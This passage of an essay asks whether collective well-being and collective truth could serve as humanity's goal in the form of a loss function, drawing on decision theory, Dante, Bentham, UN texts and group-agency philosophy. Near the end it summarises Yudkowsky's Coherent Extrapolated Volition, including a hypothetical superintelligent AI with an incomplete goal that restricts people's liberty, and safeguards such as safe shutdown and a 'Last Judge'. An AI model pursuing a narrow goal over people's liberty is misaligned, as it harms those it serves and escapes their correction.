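# Collective well-being and collective truth as humanity's goal, and the difficulty of writing it as a loss function

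## What it would take to give humanity a loss function

A loss function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the aim is to make that number as small as possible. Statisticians use loss functions to choose between estimates, and engineers use them to train machine-learning systems. One proposal in ethics is that humanity should have a stated goal, that the goal should be collective well-being and collective truth, and that it might be written as a loss function for humanity to minimise. Collective well-being means how well things go for a group of people, and collective truth means how accurate and complete the group's beliefs are, though both terms can be interpreted in several ways.

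The proposal has no canonical author. A campaign called Objective Function makes a similar one in its public statement, comparing humanity to an AI system optimising for a set goal. The campaign says that goal is currently economic growth and should be the well-being of people and all life on Earth. Its proposed goal covers collective well-being but not collective truth.

### The case for stating a goal

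A legislature may have money for a hospital or a university but not both. One side cites the lives the hospital would save, and the other cites the discoveries the university would make possible. Both may have their facts right, but the debate can go on indefinitely because the members have never agreed on what the money should achieve, so no finding about hospitals or universities would oblige anyone to concede. People drawn to a stated goal think much of politics works this way. If the members agreed on a goal, part of their dispute would become a factual question about which building lowers the loss more. The society could check after ten years whether the loss had fallen, and change course if it had not.

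Institutions already put numbers on human lives. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives two examples. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices a risk to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks, and Britain's National Health Service counts years of life gained or lost, weighted by their quality. People who object to putting numbers on lives may refuse to write a loss function for humanity, but budgets would still rely on such numbers. Writing the function down would at least expose them to criticism. Eckersley, however, concludes from the same cases that systems and bureaucracies that make high-stakes decisions about lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense at all.

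### How a loss function works

Suppose the noon temperature is 18 degrees on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday. Anna forecast 18, 20 and 19, and Ben forecast 20, 22 and 17. We can grade them by squared error, which means squaring each day's miss and averaging the results. Anna missed by 0, 0 and 4, so her squares are 0, 0 and 16 and her average is about 5.3. Ben missed by 2 every day, so his average is 4, which makes him the better forecaster by this rule.

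Without squaring, the order reverses, since Anna misses by 1.3 degrees on average and Ben by 2. Squaring penalises one large miss more heavily than several small ones. Whether to square the misses depends on how the forecast will be used, and can't be determined from the temperatures alone. A farmer who could lose a crop to a single unexpected frost has reason to prefer Ben.

Forecasters have to commit themselves before they know the outcome, so they work with expected loss: the loss in each possible case, multiplied by the probability of that case, and summed. Say that tomorrow will be 10 degrees with probability ¾ and 20 degrees with probability ¼. A forecast of *f* degrees then has an expected squared error of

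¾ (*f* − 10)² + ¼ (*f* − 20)².

The expected loss is 25 at *f* = 15, 21 at 14, and 19 at both 13 and 12. The minimum lies between those last two, at 12.5, where the expected loss is 18.75. Training a machine learning model is a similar search on a much larger scale. It adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time, in directions that lower the loss on a set of examples. The forecast of 12.5 minimises the stated loss, but by assumption tomorrow will not be 12.5 degrees, so the forecast may not help anyone choose a coat.

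Reversing the sign of a loss function gives a utility or welfare function, which one tries to maximize. "Objective function" is the general name for either.

The modern form of the idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His 1939 paper defined loss functions and treated hypothesis testing and estimation, the two main problems of statistics at the time, as special cases of a single decision problem, according to *Abraham Wald*, a biography on the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considers someone who must accept or reject a manufactured batch after inspecting a sample. The loss from accepting a bad batch grows as its defect rate rises above a threshold, and the loss from rejecting a good one grows as the rate falls below it. A sampling plan's "risk" is its expected loss plus the cost of inspection.

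In that book, Wald took the loss as "a datum of the problem", meaning that the user supplies it and the theory starts from there. He also warned that a numerical loss may be hard to set up when the decision is whether to accept a scientific hypothesis, which is a problem for a goal that includes truth. The fallback is a loss of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Wald (1949), in a paper with the same title as the later book, *Statistical Decision Functions*, also treats this simplification as theoretically interesting. Applied to everything a society believes, the rule would count a mistake about a football score as heavily as a mistake about a vaccine.

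Risk also depends on facts the decision-maker doesn't know. Wald called one procedure uniformly better than another if its risk is never higher, whatever the facts, and is lower in at least one case. For many pairs, neither procedure is uniformly better. Suppose one policy brings a loss of 2 if the climate is insensitive to emissions and 10 if it is sensitive, while a second brings a loss of 5 either way. Someone guarding against the worst case would pick the second policy. Choosing by average loss requires probabilities, and favours the first policy only if the chance of an insensitive climate exceeds 62.5 per cent. A loss function for humanity would therefore have to come with a decision about how humanity should treat uncertainty.

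### When numbers can represent a ranking

Assigning numbers to outcomes first requires a betterness ordering, a ranking of outcomes by which is better. The mathematical conditions under which numbers can represent such a ranking are well understood. For a finite list of outcomes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient.

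The first is completeness, which requires that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is hard to say that either is better or that they are exactly equal. The proposal faces a similar choice, since literacy bears on what people know and a long life on how they fare. If some goods are incommensurable in this way, no single number can represent the ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is lower.

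Economists often avoid the problem by inferring preferences from choices, which always yield a ranking because people must choose something. A loss function built this way would record what humanity does, whereas the proposal requires a standard for judging it. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, make the weaker demand that any gaps in the ranking could be filled without contradiction. But there may be many consistent ways to fill them, each giving a different loss function, and this demand does not select among them. Eckersley would leave some gaps open on purpose, using a partial order in which one outcome can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the comparison can be undecided.

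Transitivity is the other condition. If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. This fails for a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed and finds B no worse, compares B and C by safety and finds C no worse, but compares A and C by looks and prefers A. No loss function can represent these preferences, because C's loss could be no higher than B's and B's no higher than A's, yet A's would have to be lower than C's. The buyer can also be exploited. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and pay a small sum to get A back, ending up with the same car and less money. The philosopher Larry Temkin nonetheless thinks that what matters can change from one comparison to the next, which would let transitivity fail. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that the value of a fully described option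 does not depend on what it is compared with. The dispute is unsettled, but for a goal stated in terms of what is better, transitivity looks much safer to assume than completeness.

If the list of outcomes is finite, a complete and transitive ranking can always be represented by numbers. But well-being and accuracy seem to be matters of degree, and when there are infinitely many degrees, a complete and transitive ranking may have no numbers that represent it. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that adding continuity is enough, given a technical assumption that ordinary measurements satisfy. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after any small enough change to either.

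Giving well-being absolute priority over truth violates this condition. Suppose truth only breaks ties, in the way a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. Of two worlds with equal well-being, the better-informed one is better, but it becomes the worse one if it loses any well-being at all. At every level of well-being, a loss function would therefore need a gap between the loss of the ignorant world and the loss of the informed one, and gaps for different levels could not overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level would need a fraction of its own. But the fractions can be listed one after another and the points of a continuum cannot, so there are too few fractions. A person who gives well-being absolute priority over truth has a clear goal but cannot write it as a loss function if well-being varies continuously.

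So far the numbers give only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to calculate expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two 50-50 gambles, using utilities, where higher is better, instead of losses. The first gamble has prizes worth 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has prizes worth 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, so the new numbers are as good as the old ones, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

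John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this in 1944 by ranking gambles as well as prizes. If a holiday in Bangkok is exactly as good as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff, the favourite, and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, the least favourite, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. This makes distances on the scale meaningful, but it requires two conditions on gambles in addition to completeness and transitivity.

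One of these conditions is also called continuity, though it differs from Debreu's. It requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. It fails for someone who would refuse any chance of death, however small, to gain ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same person would cross a road, and so risk death, to pick up a ten-dollar note. Someone who holds that no ordinary benefit could justify any chance of human extinction has a more considered reason to reject the condition.

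The other is independence, which requires that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect which of them is better. The economist Maurice Allais described the standard case in which people violate it. Suppose one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets paying $2,400 and 33 paying $2,500, and many people now choose the larger prize. In each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should make no difference. People who choose this way often say that certainty is worth something in itself, and a whole society would not obviously be wrong to agree.

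Where all four conditions hold, there is a scale on which the better gamble always has the higher expected value, and this scale is unique except for its zero point and unit. The result concerns only one agent's ranking. Two people can place Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically on their scales even if the options run from torment to delight for one of them and from bad to fairly bad for the other. The theorems also only turn a ranking into numbers, so somebody has to supply the ranking first.

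### From a ranking to a working goal

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, by Chen and Hooker (2022), describes how one might do this for a bank that automates its mortgage decisions. The designer lists the people affected, the goals and the constraints, and defines what each person gains or loses. The designer also chooses a social welfare function, a rule that turns the well-being of many people into one number. In one version, the system minimises L − λW, where L is the model's prediction error, W is social welfare, and λ is a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in welfare.

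In outline this is the proposal at the scale of a bank: error and lost welfare in one quantity. At that scale a designer can settle the hard questions by decision. Chen and Hooker count only the loan applicants, for simplicity, though they note that the bank, its stockholders and the wider community might also have a stake. Humanity's version would have to settle the same questions in the open, and a few more besides:

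1. There must be someone whose goal it is, whether that is humanity as a body, its governments, or each person separately.
2. Each half needs a meaning. "Well-being" could refer to pleasure, to satisfied desires or to something else, and "collective truth" could refer to what most people believe or to what a society's institutions know.
3. Each meaning needs a measure, something that people can observe and count. In practice this will often be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing itself, as life expectancy might for well-being.
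4. There must be a rule for adding up people, including people not yet born. Arrow's theorem, a result about combining many rankings into one, already excludes some of the natural candidates.
5. There must be a rule for weighing the two halves, the counterpart of λ. A society without one could still track well-being and truth, but it would have two numbers and no loss function.
6. The number has to survive being optimised. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, so a figure that tracked well-being faithfully while nobody was trying to move it may come apart from well-being when everybody is.

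## Goals that have been declared in humanity's name

Philosophers and governments have named goals for humanity as a whole. Dante proposed one in *De Monarchia*, a Latin treatise on government from the early fourteenth century. He argued that the human race "taken in the aggregate" has a proper function, which is "to actualize continually the entire capacity of the possible intellect". The possible intellect, a term from medieval readings of Aristotle, is the capacity to understand what one does not yet understand.

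### Dante and Bentham

Dante reasons that a hand, a person, a household, a city and a kingdom each have a purpose, so he expects the human race to have one too. It must be something that no smaller group could do alone and that no other creature does. He rules out existing, growing and sensing, because stones, plants or animals do them too, and settles on understanding. No single person or city could understand everything, so the work takes all of humanity, and it never stops. This is a goal of collective truth that stresses the completeness of knowledge more than its accuracy.

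Dante considered peace the means to this goal, because individuals grow wise when nobody disturbs them and he held that the same is true of the human race. Liberty Fund's *Dante on Monarchy*, a summary of the treatise, quotes his remark that the message to the shepherds at Christ's birth was peace, and not riches, pleasures, length of life or health. He wanted one monarch over the whole world to keep the peace, because he believed that when many things serve one end, one of them has to direct the rest. The French philosopher Claude Lefort, in *Dante's Modernity*, credits him with being the first to imagine a universal political society under a single authority.

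Dante's inference that humanity has a goal because its parts do is weak. Passengers on a train can each have a destination without the group having one. In the last book of the Monarchia, Dante also gives humanity two goals instead of one. The emperor is to guide people to happiness in this life, and the pope is to guide them to blessedness in the next.

In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), Jeremy Bentham made "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" the measure of right and wrong. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he explained how to calculate it. For each person an act affects, one adds up the pleasures it would produce, valuing each by its intensity, duration, likelihood and a few other features, and subtracts the pains, then adds the results for everybody. With the sign reversed, this is a loss function in outline, but it lacks a unit for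 measuring pleasure.

Bentham thought a community was a fictitious body whose interest was simply the sum of its members' interests, so he did not need Dante's argument from parts to whole. In his account, knowledge counts only as far as it brings pleasure or prevents pain. Late in life he dropped the words "of the greatest number" from his greatest happiness principle, because a majority could appeal to them while ruining a minority.

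### The founding texts of 1945 to 1948

In June 1945, fifty governments signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco. Its first article lists four purposes: peace and security, friendly relations among nations, co-operation on social and economic problems and on human rights, and harmonising what nations do towards these ends. Well-being appears in Article 55 as a means to peace. The members undertake to promote higher living standards, employment, health and education, on the ground that stability and well-being are necessary for peaceful relations.

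UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), which dates from the following November and has since been amended, comes closest to pairing well-being with truth. In the preamble, the member states profess a belief in "the unrestricted pursuit of objective truth" and in letting people share their ideas and knowledge freely. They create the organisation to advance international peace and "the common welfare of mankind". They reason that ignorance of each other's lives has caused suspicion between peoples, which has too often led to war.

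States once wrote both collective well-being and collective truth into the preamble of UNESCO's constitution. UNESCO spreads knowledge for the sake of peace and welfare, the reverse of Dante, who wanted peace for the sake of knowledge. But the constitution has no rule for cases where a truth would damage peace or welfare. It also forbids the organisation to intervene in matters "essentially within" a state's domestic jurisdiction, a clause that a government censoring its own newspapers could cite. According to *Constitution of UNESCO*, a press report sent from London at the time, 350 delegates from 23 nations approved the preamble by acclamation, and Russia did not participate.

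Governments signed the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* in July 1946. It defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", so being free of illness is not enough to count as healthy. Its first article makes the organisation's objective the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Under that definition, WHO's task is to give every people as much physical, mental and social well-being as possible. Of the founding texts, this one comes nearest to an instruction to maximise well-being, but it is not an objective function because it gives no way to weigh one people's health against another's, or mental health against physical. The definition is also so demanding that hardly anyone meets it.

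The Universal Declaration of Human Rights followed on 10 December 1948. It again covers both well-being and truth, this time as individual rights. Article 25 sets out a right to a standard of living adequate for health and well-being, and Article 19 includes the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. According to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948), 48 states voted in favour, none voted against, eight abstained and two did not vote.

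An EBSCO reference article summarises the abstainers' reasons. South Africa objected to the provisions on racial discrimination, and Saudi Arabia to those on women's rights and on changing one's religion. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted more emphasis on economic and social rights. The vote was also not universal because the UN had only 58 members and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Support later broadened, and 171 states reaffirmed their commitment to the Declaration at a UN conference in Vienna in 1993.

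### Agreement on a list without agreement on the reasons

While a commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO tried to find a philosophy for it. UNESCO's first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped for a "single world culture, with its own philosophy", and his staff decided to ask thinkers around the world what human rights are based on. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes this effort in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018).

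UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in March and April 1947 and received about sixty replies, which disagreed. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that criticism had already destroyed the theory of natural rights on which earlier declarations relied. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights existed on a universal scale and thought the words would be misunderstood across languages and cultures. A committee under the historian E. H. Carr debated the replies in Paris that summer and sent its conclusions to Roosevelt's commission in August.

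In December 1947 the commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, against distributing the report to member states or using it in the drafting. Goodale writes that most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey. UNESCO's representative told the commission, in a statement held in the UN's digital library, that UNESCO's secretariat and the UN's human rights division had been in continuous contact. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have known about the survey even if the delegates did not. States adopted the Declaration a year later without the philosophical basis that UNESCO had hoped to give it.

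Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told UNESCO's conference in Mexico City in November 1947 that people who disagreed about the nature of the world could still agree on principles of action. He thought a Christian and a rationalist could both accept a democratic charter, even if each was convinced that only his own justification for it was true.

In *Man and the State* (1951), quoted by Angelus News, Jacques Maritain describes a meeting about rights where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list. They replied, "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why". Maritain was reporting their answer, though people sometimes suppose the remark was his. He played a small part in writing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*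 (Pallares Yabur, 2018).

An agreement of this kind is worth having because people with incompatible beliefs can recognise a violation together. Nobody needs a theory of human dignity to see that torture breaches a ban on torture. The agreement also survives when some people change their minds about the reasons for it. It helps much less when two items on the list conflict.

Suppose a health ministry learns during an epidemic that a vaccine causes a dangerous reaction in one recipient in a million. If it publishes the figure, some people will refuse the vaccine out of fear, and some of those will die of the disease. Two officials both accept a right to information and a right to health. One values information because people are entitled to run their own lives, so she would publish at once. The other values it because open societies tend to be healthier, so he would first want an estimate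 of the deaths. They accept the same list of rights, but they disagree about publishing because they value information for different reasons, which the list leaves out.

Maritain saw this difficulty. In the same book, he wrote that people who agree on a list of rights will differ on how those rights should limit one another, depending on which value they rank highest.

The Declaration has a loose rule for conflicts. Under Article 29, the law may limit rights to protect other people's rights and to meet "the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that made part of the Declaration binding, is more specific. A state may restrict the freedom to impart information when necessary to protect public health, but it may never suspend the ban on torture, even in an emergency. Someone still has to judge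 what is "necessary" in the vaccine case, and the treaty contains no number that would settle it.

In a small example of the general problem, each outcome has one loss for well-being and one for truth. Outcome A has losses of 1 and 4, B has 4 and 1, and C has 5 and 5. Anyone who accepts both goals, for whatever reasons, will prefer A and B to C, but the list of goals alone doesn't determine how A ranks against B.

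Longer lists leave more pairs of outcomes unranked. If each of two outcomes is equally likely to be ahead on any item, independently of the other items, the chance that one is ahead on all *n* items is 2 × (½)ⁿ. That is one half for two items and 1 in 512 for ten.

### The Sustainable Development Goals and the Pact for the Future

In September 2015 the 193 member states of the UN adopted the 2030 Agenda by consensus. Its 17 Sustainable Development Goals and 169 targets are the most detailed statement of shared aims that governments have produced. If the goals were independent and two policies were equally likely to do better on each, one policy would beat the other on all 17 about once in 65,536 comparisons. Clear winners are more common than that because the goals are related. A country that reduces hunger, for example, usually improves health as well. But some goals still conflict. One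 target is economic growth of at least 7 per cent a year in the least developed countries, while another goal calls for urgent action on climate change. A poor country choosing between a cheap coal plant and a more expensive solar one can find support for either in the Agenda.

Governments attached no weights to the goals in the 2030 Agenda. They called them "integrated and indivisible" and left each state to set its own national targets. A finance minister with a fixed budget has to trade some goals against others every year, although "indivisible" could be read as ruling that out. Because the Agenda doesn't specify how much progress on one goal is worth giving up for another, the minister has to decide.

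The third goal of the UN's 2030 Agenda is to ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages. No goal is devoted to truth, though the fourth concerns education and a target under the sixteenth concerns public access to information. A government could meet both while most of its citizens held false beliefs, because schooling and access to information only contribute to accurate belief, and the Agenda has no target for accurate belief itself.

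The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024. Its 56 actions include a renewed commitment to the 2030 Agenda. An annexed agreement on digital technology adds commitments on "information integrity", which roughly means access to reliable information. The Pact also called for measures of progress to use alongside gross domestic product. An expert group responded in May 2026 with a report whose core objective is "equitable, inclusive and sustainable well-being" (United Nations, 2026). Governments have welcomed the report but have not adopted that objective.

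The Pact passed without a vote on the text as a whole, which hid some dissent. Russia tried to amend it at the last minute, and two days after its adoption Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that his country dissociated itself from the Pact.

### How far the consensus still holds

The largest break came in March 2025, when the US delegation told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the 2030 Agenda and the Sustainable Development Goals, and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. The delegation described the goals as a form of soft global governance at odds with American sovereignty. This is mainly an objection to who sets the goals, and a government could raise it while still wanting its citizens to be healthy and well informed.

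The United States has also turned against both organisations whose constitutions come closest to the proposal. President Trump ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Ahmad (2025), in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump’s Decision*, reported that WHO had received the formal letter and that the exit would follow a year later. The US government declared the withdrawal complete in January 2026.

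The State Department gave notice in July 2025 that the US would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's constitution, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the following year, so the US remains a member until the end of 2026. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* quotes the department's spokesperson, who called the Sustainable Development Goals a "globalist, ideological agenda" and also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine.

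These two are part of a wider retreat. A presidential memorandum of January 2026 directed the US to leave 66 international organisations, according to *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a September report by the Chinese outlet 环球网. The outlet also reported that the US had given notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group.

The US has left UNESCO twice before, in the 1980s and in 2018, and returned both times, most recently in 2023. The other members have not repealed any of the texts. But a declaration by states lasts only as long as states continue to agree to it. One of the most powerful states has explicitly withdrawn its agreement to the 2030 Agenda, so for now those goals are shared by most governments rather than by all of humanity.

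### Goals, lists and constraints

The texts differ in form as well as content. A goal names one thing to bring about, so outcomes can be ranked by how far they achieve it. A list names several such things without specifying how much of one to give up for more of another. A constraint rules out some actions and leaves the rest unranked. Most of the texts that states have adopted mix these forms, so the table gives the main one for each.

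| Text | Main form | Place of well-being | Place of truth or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante, early 14th century | Goal | Long life and health rank below peace | The end itself |
| Bentham, 1776 and 1789 | Goal | The end itself | A means to happiness |
| UN Charter, 1945 | List, with peace first | Partly a means to peace | Co-operation on education and culture |
| UNESCO constitution, 1945 | Goal in two parts, peace and welfare | Part of the goal | A shared belief and a means |
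| WHO constitution, 1946 | Goal | The end itself, under the name of health | A means to health |
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | Constraints, with some goals | A right to an adequate standard of living | A right to seek and share information |
| 2030 Agenda, 2015 | List | One goal of 17 | Education and access to information |
| Pact for the Future, 2024 | List | Spread over many actions | Commitments on reliable information |

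States have endorsed well-being as a goal and the pursuit of truth as a principle. None of these texts makes accurate belief a goal equal to well-being, and none sets a weight between accuracy and welfare, as the mortgage lender's designer had to do with λ.

The Universal Declaration is also hard to turn into a loss function because it bans torture. An ordinary weighted sum could include torture only as a penalty, and however large the penalty, the function would favour torture if the gain elsewhere were big enough. To respect the Declaration, humanity would have to treat the ban as a constraint and minimise its loss only over the options that the ban allows. The loss function alone would therefore not be enough to guide it.

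## Whether humanity can have a goal at all

"Humanity's goal" can mean a goal that each person holds, a goal that humanity holds as a single agent, or a goal that people would agree on after enough reflection. The proposal to minimise a loss for humanity may make sense under one of these meanings but not the others.

### A goal that everyone holds

Nearly everyone wants their own life to go well, but it doesn't follow that they share a goal. Two runners in a race may both want to win, but only one of them can. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that people's desire not to starve is much stronger than their desire that people in general not starve. For collective well-being to be everyone's goal, each person would have to want things to go well for the whole group, including strangers and rivals. Many people give this some weight, but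 a single dissenter would make it false that everyone holds the goal. If only most people hold it, calling it humanity's goal requires a further argument.

Even if everyone agreed on the goal, they might have no way of pursuing it together. Suppose every fisherman on a lake wants the fish stock to recover. Each may keep fishing anyway, because one boat's restraint makes little difference and the others may not follow.

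### Humanity as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups, including companies, trade unions, governments and churches, are agents in their own right. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), a paper on the book, sets out their three conditions for agency. An agent has beliefs or other representations of how things are, has desires or preferences, and can process these and act on them. To be an agent, a group therefore needs joint attitudes, a procedure for turning them into decisions, and members who carry the decisions out.

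In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that an agent can pursue its goal by different means as circumstances change. He doesn't count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns towards the sun, because it lacks this flexibility. A robot that sets fallen bottles upright has it if the robot adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing in how they are organised settles what they would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a club has procedures for making new plans, and these usually settle what it would do if circumstances changed.

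Pettit also requires the members to go along with the group knowingly, though not necessarily willingly. A worker who joins because the alternative is starvation still counts. The group also needs a voice that can make commitments on its behalf, and it must honour those commitments.

Humanity meets these conditions poorly. It has billions of people with beliefs and desires, but no procedure for forming a joint view or making a joint decision. The UN comes closest, but it is an organisation of states, and most General Assembly resolutions do not bind them. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in twenty years, anyone trying to predict humanity's response could only predict what the United States, China and other bodies would do, and how they would bargain.

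The philosopher Bill Wringe accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity is not an agent. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* (2020), he observes that on many accounts of collective agency the world's population clearly doesn't qualify. The less demanding accounts don't help much, because philosophers designed them for small groups whose members can talk face to face. A world state might make humanity an agent, since a ruler like Dante's universal monarch would supply the decision procedure it lacks.

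### Duties without an agent

If only agents can have duties, and humanity is not an agent, then humanity has no duty to pursue collective well-being. Wringe's *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010) rejects the claim that only agents can have duties, partly to answer a standard objection to subsistence rights. Critics say that if everyone had a right to enough food, someone would have a duty to provide it, and no one does. Wringe answers that the duty falls on humanity as a last resort.

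One argument for limiting duties to agents is that "ought" implies "can", and only agents can do things. Wringe replies that it may be enough that a group could become an agent. A debtor with no cash, for example, still has to repay a loan if he can go to the bank. Another argument is that a duty makes sense only if there is someone who can be told about it and can deliberate. Wringe accepts this but says that this person need not be the one who has the duty. If young children ought not to make a lot of noise in a theatre, one should speak to their parents. The parents must then keep the children fairly quiet, which they can't do simply by keeping quiet themselves.

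Humanity's obligations have to be addressed to individuals, who must organise to meet them. Wringe gives the example of Germany in 1945. One might hold that the German people had a responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice under the law, though no German state existed to do it. No individual could hold anyone legally liable, but individuals could help set up a state with a legal system that would.

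Wringe's 2020 paper adds a case where there is no time to organise. A boat is sinking near land, and it will stay afloat only if the passengers who can swim jump out. One swimmer leaving would not be enough. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, they can't say in their defence that they were unable to prevent it, because together they could have, even though they were not a collective agent.

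Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, thinks humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable and can probably also alleviate global warming. But she thinks it has no obligation to do what it can, because obligations exist to guide decisions and humanity does not make decisions. Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, defends joint duties for people in unstructured groups. According to Wringe, though, she denies that humanity as a whole can have such duties, because its members can't co-ordinate.

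The boat is an easy case because each swimmer can see what to do. The philosopher Felix Pinkert would say that a group is immediately able to do something only if one plan stands out and each member believes that her own part in it is needed. Wringe grants that humanity probably fails the belief requirement, but he rejects the requirement because he thinks a group's lack of such beliefs should not by itself excuse it as unable to act. No single plan stands out for a goal as broad as collective well-being, either. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since on both views the work of organising falls to individuals and the bodies they have already formed.

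A loss function can also serve as a standard for judging outcomes, even if nobody has adopted it as a goal. A historian can judge that the fourteenth century went badly for Europeans without supposing that Europe had a goal. Such judgements require no group agent, but minimising the loss does require agents of some kind, and for now they would have to be states, organisations and individual people.

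### Whether humanity already optimises growth

The Objective Function campaign claims that humanity currently optimises for economic growth, which seems to assume that humanity already has a goal. The world has become much richer, but as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in the Forethought essay, very few people in history have tried to enrich the whole world. Most wanted wealth for themselves and those close to them, and trade let both sides gain. In Collins's smaller example, buyers and sellers standardise the price of milk, though none of them sets out to.

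Any group can be described as optimising something. If history as it actually happened scores 1 and every other possible history scores 0, humanity has maximised its score. The claim about growth therefore has content only if it predicts what people would do in other circumstances, as Pettit's test requires. The evidence for this is mixed. Many governments aim at growth and change their policies when it slows. But people also retire early and take holidays, and governments fight wars and restrict immigration, even though this often reduces output. Growth seems to be one of several goals for many agents and a by-product of what others do.

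If this is right, persuading "humanity" to replace growth with well-being would not be enough, because the aims and incentives of particular governments, firms and people need to change. Well-being and truth might also come about as by-products, as wealth did. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a ship whose crew care only about their pay, but reach the right island because they get paid for doing their jobs. Almost any plan requires some knowledge, so people would pursue a good deal of truth without valuing it for itself, though probably less than if they did. Someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with more than someone who wants books only to be well read. Similarly, a society that wanted knowledge only for its uses would neglect knowledge that had none, and might prefer a useful falsehood to the truth.

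### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, looks for humanity's goal in what people would want under better conditions. He is asking what to have a superintelligent AI do, and he doesn't trust any programmer, himself included, to write down the answer. He imagines human values as a utility function with hundreds of components. If a designer copied only the first ten, even perfectly, the AI would disregard the rest. It might keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. A goal made up only of collective well-being and collective truth faces the same objection, unless "well-being" is broad enough to include liberty and everything else people care about.

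Yudkowsky's method starts with individuals. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes to be, and had matured in the company of others. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he wants to protect other people, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and without the hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

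The result may be unpredictable (he calls this "spread"), contradictory ("muddle"), or hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance").

Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Ruling something out also takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. Suppose that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Two days after writing the essay, he began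 to doubt these rules because they might make the first version of the system too hard to replace.

Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. Yudkowsky would let it try a few plausible definitions of "want", such as one that extrapolates further, but not invent agreement. If nothing coherent emerges, then humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and the system should shut down safely.

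He has some reasons to expect coherence. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct. Hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But he admits that his belief that most people want to be better is only an intuition and worthless as evidence. He also accepts that a coherent 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise the other 20. As a safeguard, he proposes a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the system but not edit the result.

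On this account, nobody can know in advance that humanity's goal is well-being and truth. The method does rely on truth, because it counts only the wishes people would have if they knew more. The extrapolation would have to determine whether they would then want truth for its own sake.

### Agreement on means, and bargaining

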